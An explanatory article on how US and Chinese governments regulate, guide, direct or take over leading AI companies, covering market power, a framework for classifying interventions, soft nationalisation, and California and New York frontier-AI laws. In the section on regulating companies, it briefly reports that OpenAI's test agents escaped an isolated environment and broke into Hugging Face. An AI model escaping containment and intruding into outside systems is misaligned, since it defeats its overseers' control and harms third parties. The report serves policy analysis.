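# Government intervention in AI companies: regulation, guidance, direction and takeover in the United States and China

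## Leading AI companies, their power and the state

Government intervention in AI companies is any act by which a state tries to change what an AI developer builds, releases, sells or owns. It ranges from published rules for a whole industry to the seizure of a single firm. Most interventions concern the leading AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their systems, such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese.

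### Which companies lead

The leading US companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. For China, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, with 65 points, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

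Estimates of how far China trails depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four months to 14. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an estimate more favourable to China from Bloomberg Intelligence, which in October put the gap at 3 per cent on a benchmark called LiveBench. But LiveBench scores are close together near the top (81.1 for DeepSeek, 83.4 for Anthropic), and only three of its best 15 models were Chinese. Overall, China is probably some months behind. The gap is similar in cyber skills, which interest governments more than most other skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level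 with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

Like many Chinese models, GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download and run. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese businesses and government services now use such models widely. Publishing the weights limits what a state can do later, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

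### Why there are so few

The main reason so few companies lead in AI is the computing power, or compute, that training requires. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2. He expected costs to rise until almost no company could pay to train a frontier model, and thought governments would have to monitor only the five to ten biggest companies.

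Very few firms can make the specialised chips that provide compute. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2023 Nvidia designed 80 to 95 per cent of the graphics processors for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only seller of the machines that print the smallest circuits. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

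China's AI developers are at a disadvantage because US export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, keep the best chips from them. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second when running models at low precision; Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

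The data centres that house AI chips also have few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The developers with the best models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Anthropic rents a whole data centre from its competitor xAI in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half.

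Leading AI companies also raise and spend very large sums. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of the year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its prospectus also lists $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. In November it sold shares to the public for a further $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. But investors can change their minds. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one October day, which The Business Times' *Big Tech’s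 US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) connects to doubts about whether the spending will pay off.

Skilled people go where there is more compute and higher pay. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019; 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Qian adds that a shortage of compute also puts researchers off, because they cannot try out their ideas.

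Many companies make less capable models, even though very few compete at the top. China alone has more than 1,100 large language models, and their developers are in a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

### What kinds of power the companies hold

Market power is the ability to set terms that customers and competitors have to accept. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, finds four areas where large technology companies can use it: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach users. A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer might give that developer scarce chips before its competitors. High charges for moving data elsewhere make it expensive for customers to leave. Corrigan also describes a subtler harm from AT&T, the former US telephone monopoly, which invented the answering machine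 and the speakerphone but kept both off the market for fear of hurting its own business.

Political influence is separate from financial power, although money contributes to it. Sitaraman and Narechania mention lobbying and the control that a few AI companies could gain over the information people see. The companies also know more than officials do about what their models can do, which gives them a strong voice when governments write rules for AI. It is hard to measure how much these advantages affect government decisions. Governments and the companies also depend on each other, since the companies need the state's help with electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. When Anthropic's shares began trading and its value reached about $2 trillion, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan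 Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), which few government suppliers say.

The promise matters more because these companies control a technology that states want for their security. Anthropic's model Mythos is so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had also ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. A company that controls such technology can refuse military demands. The article reports no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are as deeply involved with their country's military, so this form of power seems, for now, to be mainly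 an American problem.

It is useful to distinguish these kinds of power because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A small firm with one dangerous model has security power regardless of its market share. If a court split a dominant developer in two, customers might get better prices, but two companies would then hold the model that worried military officials.

### What a state can do

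The means of intervention fall into four groups, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

- Regulation is a general rule, announced beforehand, that binds everyone who fits its description, like the law that airline pilots must hold a licence.
- Guidance is a request, recommendation or agreed commitment that carries no formal penalty for refusal, as when a water authority asks households to stop sprinkling their lawns in a dry summer.
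- Direction is an instruction to a named company about a particular decision, with a penalty behind it, as when a food inspector orders one restaurant to close its kitchen until the refrigerators work.
- Appropriation means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, or takes command of its operations, as when a government takes over a bankrupt railway and runs the trains itself.

In practice, a company finds it hard to refuse a request from an official who also decides on its permits, even if the official describes the request as voluntary.

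### Owning a company and controlling its decisions

The owners of a company do not always control it, as Anthropic's share sale shows. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one, Class A, to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this arrangement with those at Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out how the votes are divided. Each Class A share carries one vote, but all Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters. An entity of the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 per cent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, holds the single Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove most of the board.

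A government that bought every Class A share would have a very large claim on the profits, but it could still lose any general vote by 49.9 to 50.1 and would not choose most of the directors. Even if someone got hold of the trust's share, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. Who has final control is still debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

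A state can also control what a company does without owning any of its shares, as the US government did in June 2026 when it had Anthropic restrict access to its new model Fable 5. An article in the Cairo Review argues that the main dispute is now over authority over releases, more than ownership. It calls the American trend soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over companies that stay in private hands. People dispute the term, with some reason, because it covers measures as different as a duty to file reports and command over what a company may sell. For China, the article prefers the term "state steering", meaning that the government shapes what private developers do through purchases, standards, model registration and the supply of compute, and seldom needs to own them.

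Other companies can also hold some control. Public reports suggest that the warning to officials about Fable 5 came from Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models.

### Who acts for the state

"The government" is a loose word in both countries. These are the bodies that matter most to an AI developer.

| Country | Body | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress | Passes laws and budgets; gives the president and agencies most of their powers over companies |
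| | President | Issues executive orders, which instruct agencies within the powers that the constitution and Congress grant |
| | Department of Commerce | Runs export controls; tests new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| | Department of War (the Pentagon) and intelligence agencies | Buy and use models; set terms for suppliers and can exclude them |
| | Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice | Enforce competition law; the commission also protects consumers |
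| | States | Pass their own AI laws, sue companies, and write the company law under which firms such as Anthropic (in Delaware) exist |
| | Courts | Can suspend or strike down what the others do |
| China | Communist Party | Sets the political line and stands above all state bodies; has party organisations inside many private companies |
| | State Council | The cabinet; issues national regulations and plans |
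| | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The internet regulator; makes rules on online content and data, and registers AI models that serve the public |
| | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Enforces competition law and reviews mergers; took a leading part in the campaign against internet platforms that began in 2020 |
| | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The planning commission; steers large investments and helps screen foreign ones for security risks |
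| | Local governments | Offer subsidies, land and cheap computing; carry out much of what Beijing decides |

American government bodies can block one another, which protects companies but can also leave it unclear who is in charge. According to The Cairo Review, White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and laboratories seem to have improvised the procedure during the Fable 5 affair. China's regulators start with more supervisory powers and answer to a single party, and a company has little hope of using a court to stop a decision that the party leadership wants. But Beijing is restrained by its need for private laboratories to keep up with American ones, because a laboratory that spends most of its time answering to officials may lose its best researchers.

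### Reducing power or moving it

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can make decisions that bind or harm many, with little to stop them. Those few can be businessmen, officials, or a combination of the two.

The central question about any intervention is whether it reduces concentrated power or only moves it. Sitaraman and Narechania describe a telephone rule that reduced it by requiring companies to let customers take their numbers to a competitor, which gave customers some of the power the companies had held over them. An order to hold back an AI model moves a decision from the chief executive to an official, and whether the public is any safer from abuse depends on what can stop the official, such as a judge, a legislature, a duty to publish reasons or an election. Some measures might increase the power of both the state and the leading companies. A strict licensing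 rule for training large models could give a ministry a veto and also protect companies that already hold licences from new competitors.

Only a handful of companies lead AI development. Belfield considers this an advantage for public safety, because a regulator has few firms to deal with. The small number would also make it easier for a government to control the technology for its own ends.

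## How to tell regulation, guidance, direction and appropriation apart

The name officials give an act can be misleading. A regulator can label a letter "guidance" even though its recipients would not dare ignore it, and a government can call a purchase of shares a partnership. Asking six questions is a more reliable way to classify an act, whether American or Chinese.

### Six questions for any government act

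1. Whom does the act address? The wording can mislead. If only one developer trains models above the size that a rule mentions, the rule is close to an order.
2. What legal authority does it cite? Officials who give orders normally have to point to a statute, or to a rule made under one. Officials who cite nothing may only be asking, or they may be counting on the company's fear of their other powers.
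3. What follows refusal? The answer has to include penalties that nobody has written down. A company that turns down an ordinary government contract loses the sale and nothing more. If officials then shut it out of unrelated work, it has suffered a penalty.
4. Who makes the final decision? A company may hear the government's view and still do as it likes, or an official may be able to overrule it.
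5. Who receives the money or assets? Most rules cost a company something without enriching the state. When shares, revenue or equipment pass to the state, the act is at least partly appropriation.
6. Can a court review it? The right to sue means little if nobody uses it. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Anthropic negotiated over the export controls that the US government put on its models in June 2026 and did not go to court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue.

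These are the typical answers for each kind of act.

| Question | Regulation | Guidance | Direction | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Every company that fits a description | One company or many | One named company | Usually one named company |
| What authority does it cite? | A statute, or a published rule made under one | Often none, or a general policy | A power to give orders in particular cases | A power to seize or command, or a contract of sale |
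| What follows refusal? | A penalty that the rule sets beforehand | Nothing formal | A ban, a fine or the loss of a licence | The state takes control anyway, unless the deal was voluntary |
| Who makes the final decision? | The company, within the rule | The company | The government, on that one matter | The government, as owner or commander |
| Who receives money or assets? | Nobody, apart from fees and fines | Nobody | Usually nobody; the company bears the loss | The state, with or without compensation to the owners |
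| Can a court review it? | Yes, both the rule and its use | With difficulty, as there is no formal act to attack | Yes, but often after the damage | Yes, mostly on authority and price |

The last row describes the United States. In China, courts give companies little protection and instructions may not cite any law, so it is more useful to ask what happens to a company that refuses. A laboratory that ignores a friendly suggestion from Beijing may risk losing government contracts and access to computing power.

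Real interventions often fit more than one category. A legislature makes a licensing rule as it makes other regulation, but applying the rule comes close to direction because an official decides each application. Government shareholdings are also hard to classify, because the amount of property the government takes doesn't always match the control it gains. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* recounts that in August 2025 the US government converted unpaid grants and defence money into a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, without a board seat. Its holding in U.S. Steel is much smaller, a golden share with special rights, but according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

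The question about money helps identify appropriation that would otherwise be classed as something else. In the same month, Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they handed over 15 per cent of their revenue there. This was formally export licensing, but taking a share of revenue in exchange for a licence has an element of appropriation. According to Persuasion, the arrangement may be unconstitutional.

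### A request to wait 30 days

Guidance can become direction without any change in the wording. In a hypothetical case, a government asks a developer to hold back a new model for 30 days so that officials can test it. No law obliges the company to agree. The model would earn $20 million a day and lost sales are not recovered, so complying costs the company 30 × $20 million = $600 million.

The same government has another power, which it could use to ban the model for 100 days. A ban would cost 100 × $20 million = $2 billion. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's own estimate, that refusal leads to a ban. Refusal then costs *p* × $2 billion on average, and a company that only counts money complies when

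*p* × $2 billion > $600 million, that is, when *p* > 30 per cent.

If the chance of a ban is 10 per cent, refusing to wait costs the company $200 million on average, so it releases its model. If the chance is 50 per cent, refusing costs $1 billion on average, so it waits. The letter asking it to wait can be identical in both cases. The chance of a ban may have risen because an official banned a competitor's model or a minister made an angry speech.

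The 30 per cent threshold is the length of the delay divided by the length of the ban, so the $20 million does not affect it. A model that earned a tenth as much would have the same threshold. A short delay is therefore easier to extract by threat than a long one. If the government asked for 90 days, the company would give in only if it thought a ban more than 90 per cent likely. Jones Walker, another law firm, says that the administration cut the real American review window from 90 days to 30 because critics saw it as a tax on competitiveness. A shorter window costs the company less, but it also takes a weaker threat to enforce.

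The threat of a ban is also much weaker if a company that complies might be banned anyway. Suppose that a company which waits the full 30 days still faces a 10 per cent chance of the ban. The expected cost of waiting rises from $600 million to $800 million, and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. This is a realistic worry. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government still imposed export controls on it.

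The result changes even more if the company expects a judge to lift any ban after 20 days. A ban would then cost $400 million, less than the $600 million cost of waiting, so even a certain ban would not persuade a company that considers only money to wait. The actual controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and ended by negotiation. Nobody could have known that on the first day, when the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

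Officials can get the same effect with a favour. If they hint that a cooperative company will get quicker permits, worth $200 million to it, the net cost of waiting is only $400 million and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

Real companies also weigh other factors. Some would wait even with no risk of a ban because they agree that the tests are sensible, in which case the request works as guidance should. Others would give in even if the risk were well below 30 per cent, because a ban can frighten investors even after it ends.

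### When a request counts as an order

The calculation depends on what the company believes, which outsiders cannot see, so American courts have had to find signs they can check, mostly in disputes over speech. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA's complaint alleged that in 2018 Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their unrelated infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. She then sent insurers and banks letters with the word "Guidance" in the title, which "encouraged" them to review their ties to such groups.

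The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. They relied on a 1963 case about a state commission that blacklisted publications but could not impose penalties itself. Compliance with the commission's notices was still not voluntary, because the recipient reasonably understood them as a threat. Whether Lloyd's had heard a threat or an inducement did not matter, since it could reasonably take either as coercion.

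Several appeals courts use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that these are only "guideposts". He said the question is whether the conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action.

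Suppose that, in the invented case, a polite official in the department that grants export licences makes the request by telephone. He mentions no penalty, but two weeks earlier his department banned a competitor's model. His tone and silence about penalties suggest persuasion, but his authority and the company's fear suggest coercion, and the recent ban makes that fear reasonable. This is probably direction, though a judge could see it otherwise. The company might also have no claim under *Vullo*, which protects against officials who punish or suppress speech, since an official who delays a model because it could help hackers is not obviously doing either.

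The events of June 2026 look a lot like this. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that offered developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order counted as guidance under the six questions. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden controls now makes it risky to stay out of the review. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the controls an implicit threat to every future model and the programme voluntary "in name only". The trade publication PYMNTS reported that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case they too ended up with export controls.

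This is good evidence that companies were afraid, and fear raises *p*. It is weaker evidence that the government meant to punish refusal, because Anthropic had cooperated with the review before the government imposed the controls. The center's argument that the government meant to punish Anthropic rests partly on the company's separate contract dispute with the Pentagon. But a company can decide to wait without knowing what officials intended. If enough developers wait for approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

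### What people mean by soft nationalisation

Regulation, guidance, direction and appropriation each describe a single act, but much of the debate is about what many such acts lead to together. The disputed term "soft nationalisation" belongs to this debate. The researchers Cheng and Katzke, who gave the fullest account of it in 2024, apply the term to every policy lever that gives the state more control short of full ownership.

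They predict that the US government will take more control of AI companies as its security worries grow, because private American laboratories lead in AI, advanced AI will affect the balance of power between countries, and the government puts military and technological superiority first. They doubt that it will buy or seize the companies. Several of the laboratories' owners are worth more than $1 trillion each, and the laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their owners' businesses. A takeover would also bring lawsuits and could slow the research that gives the country its lead, and officials could get most of what they want with less expense and disruption.

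Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of levers in four groups and arrange the options in most sets from mild to severe. They do not recommend any of the levers.

| Group | What the state would influence | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, leadership, joint projects | Monitoring of usage and incidents | Merging laboratory teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Training, customers, uses, computing power | A duty to report large training runs | A ban on training above a threshold |
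| Security | Staff, research, cybersecurity, containment | Security clearances for key researchers | Government employment of key researchers |
| Finance | Shares, profits, taxes | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Purchase of the whole company |

They also describe how a government might combine levers. In their mildest scenario, set in 2027, foreign states lure away American researchers with enormous salaries, so Washington restricts researchers' travel, places liaison officers in the laboratories and pays for joint research. In the most severe, set in 2035, a biotech startup finds an AI method that makes bioweapons easy to design. The government buys the startup outright and bans private research on the method.

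The forecast has held up fairly well so far. One of the levers is blocking access for categories of foreign customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as the first use of export controls to keep foreigners from a frontier model.

One critic of the account argued that price and lawsuits would hardly matter to a government that feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cheng and Katzke answered that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that officials want only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons work and China's access. Their answer is convincing as long as officials want only those kinds of control, but a government that wanted to decide what every laboratory researches would have much more reason to take the companies over.

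*What AI nationalization could really look like*, by Ufberg, reports the view of Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, that there are "different degrees of nationalization". The most direct is for the state to buy a company. Hammond thinks this is implausible because AI companies are so expensive and the government would probably damage them. The state could also nationalise part of the profits through a public wealth fund. Hammond sees a plausible case for such a fund, but does not endorse Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock, with voting shares and board seats for the public. He thinks it much more likely that Washington will steer the companies through purchasing rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House.

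The R Street Institute instead distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, which is outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation, which consists of equity stakes and partnerships that share the wealth. It opposes both because it thinks politicians would start to pick winners and companies would compete for official favour. It prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, so it does not treat every rule as a step towards nationalisation.

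Whether an intervention counts as soft nationalisation therefore depends on the definition used. R Street's definition covers the government's stake in Intel, which came without a board seat. It does not cover the order that took Fable 5 off the market, although that order gave the government more say over an AI company than a passive shareholding would. Cheng and Katzke's definition covers both, but it also covers a one-off government contract. The practice seems to be spreading even in R Street's narrower sense. R Street counted government stakes in a dozen companies in June 2026. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts 40 in November and calls them bids for control, though the two may have used different counting methods.

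### Does the term make ordinary regulation look like seizure?

The objection is that most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them nationalised. Drug companies own their inventions and sell them at a profit, but they must convince a panel of experts before a medicine reaches patients. The AI strategist Charles Jennings, whom Ufberg also interviewed, wants the same arrangement for the most powerful AI models. Calling this any sort of nationalisation could turn people against a safety rule they would otherwise accept.

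Some uses of the term deserve this criticism. Kalash (2026) says in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders and export controls, and that by this definition it has already begun. By the same definition, the nationalisation of farming also began long ago. Cheng and Katzke accepted part of the objection when a reader raised it, agreeing that the term does not suit many of their levers individually, especially monitoring and oversight.

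Rules that are harmless one at a time can together leave a company with few decisions of its own. Suppose a developer's researchers need security clearances, its training runs need a permit, and officials vet its customers and test each model before release. Each rule might be general, published and open to challenge in court, so anyone applying the six questions to one rule at a time would classify each as regulation. Yet the company would decide little for itself beyond its prices. To see the combined effect, an analyst has to go through the company's main decisions (what to train, when to release it, whom to serve, for which uses) and ask who has the final say on each. The Cairo Review, which gives authority over releases more weight than ownership, likewise warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

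The term is useful for that sum if whoever uses it can name the decisions that have moved to the state, but it is a poor label for any single act. Kalash himself needs the finer distinctions when he proposes remedies. He wants legislatures to set content, safety and liability rules in general laws, and independent regulators and courts to enforce them. He doesn't want the state to use its position as a shareholder to intervene in these matters.

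## Making binding rules for AI developers

A legislature writing a general rule for AI developers has to decide what the rule covers, how large a model or company must be to fall under it, what the company has to do, and what happens if it doesn't. American states have mostly required large developers to publish information, while China requires AI services offered to the public to pass an official check before launch.

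### The model, its use or the company

Colorado's SB24-205 regulates how AI is used. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), it covers AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about areas such as jobs, education and health care. Developers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and organisations that use the systems must assess their effects every year. A rule like this doesn't restrict which models a company can train, but it creates paperwork for every hospital and employer that uses a covered system. It also does little about a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that person would ignore the assessment requirement.

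A rule that targets AI models applies however they are used. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company rather than individual models. A law could apply to any firm that spends more than a set annual amount on AI research or compute. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change faster than regulators can rewrite the rules. Some dangers also come from how a company operates and have little to do with any one model's properties. For example, a company might guard its research secrets badly or fail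 to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system.

An incident in July 2026 supports their argument. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on experimental models, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late, whereas a rule about how large developers run their tests would have covered them.

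Regulating by company size might miss a small firm that uses an efficient method to train a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules about models and uses but give them less weight. The main American laws and bills now combine the two approaches, with a compute threshold for the model and a financial threshold for the company.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 order also used for reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, was a rough guess at where the next generation of models would begin. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly the threshold became outdated. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved through a new kind of training and more computing time for each answer. A small version, o1-mini, beat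 many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

The same threshold can also become too strict. As compute gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass 10^26, and regulators spend their time on companies nobody is worried about. It is also hard to say what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through. If the law is unclear about whether to include that compute, a company can leave it out of its total to stay just under the threshold.

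Updating the threshold helps only if officials can both raise and lower it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, would require an official to review the thresholds at least every two years but would allow only increases. Increases would account for compute getting cheaper, but if better methods produced dangerous abilities below 10^26, Congress would have to pass a new law. California's SB 53 instead requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year from January 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and lawmakers decide whether to adopt them.

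Another option is to define which models are covered by the danger they pose. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition would not become outdated, but a company could not tell in advance whether its model was covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous, and that a model is likely to acquire them during training, when they are hardest to measure.

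Money thresholds have gaps too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would avoid the duties specific to large developers, unless an affiliate had the required revenue.

### Disclosure, testing or approval

Disclosure rules require the least work from the government. The company publishes what it has tested and how it manages risks, but it still decides when to release its models. Officials, journalists and competitors can then check what it has said. The weakness is that a company can publish a long description of a poor test.

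Compulsory testing lets officials examine the model themselves. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Warner's Secure AI Act, which would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. The similar review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Even under Warner's bill, the government could not block a release or require changes. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy.

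A waiting period set by statute costs a company less than a sudden request to wait. If a finished model would earn $20 million a day, a sudden request to wait 21 days would cost the company $420 million. A developer that knows about the waiting period in advance can hand over the model while still preparing the launch, and may lose almost nothing.

Prior approval gives officials the most power and requires the most skill, because they have to understand a new model well enough to refuse it for good reasons. If they don't, they will either approve everything or delay everything, and companies will find it hard to predict which. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the US government lacks technical expertise in AI, which is a reason to start with disclosure and add stronger powers as officials learn.

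### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law distinguishes frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model above a compute threshold, from large frontier developers, which also have annual gross revenue above $500 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations and notes that affiliates' revenue counts, potentially including that of major investors. A new AI company with a wealthy investor may therefore face the heavier duties of a large frontier developer from the start.

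The main duties are these.

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report on its model, with the release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
- Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and must follow it. Their reports include the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.
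- Developers report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that risks death or injury, within 15 days and in some cases within 24 hours, as the law firm ZwillGen sets out.
- Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The digest of the bill on CalMatters shows that these reports are exempt from public-records requests.
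- No frontier developer may stop the employees whom the law covers from reporting a danger to public safety or a breach of the law.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation equals around 16 minutes of its sales. The risk of embarrassment probably matters more than the fine. The law is also limited because each company writes the framework it must obey, and a vague framework is hard to break. One sign that the law works would be frameworks that name a test, a result and what the company will do if a model reaches that result.

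New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)* notes that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company based in California is covered if its models are deployed in New York. Like SB 53, the act has two tiers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) lists the duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents.

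The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law now defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million, whereas the earlier text used compute. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York went further than California on one point by letting its Department of Financial Services, whose former head was the defendant in the *Vullo* case, write and enforce additional rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies will not know the full cost of the law until the department uses that power.

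### The dispute over state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national standard. Congress usually does this through pre-emption, passing a law that overrides state law on the same subject, but it has not done so for AI. On 11 December 2025 the president therefore ordered federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. According to a department memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force planned to argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise illegal. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with laws it considered onerous.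 Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and that by June the effort had stalled in the courts.

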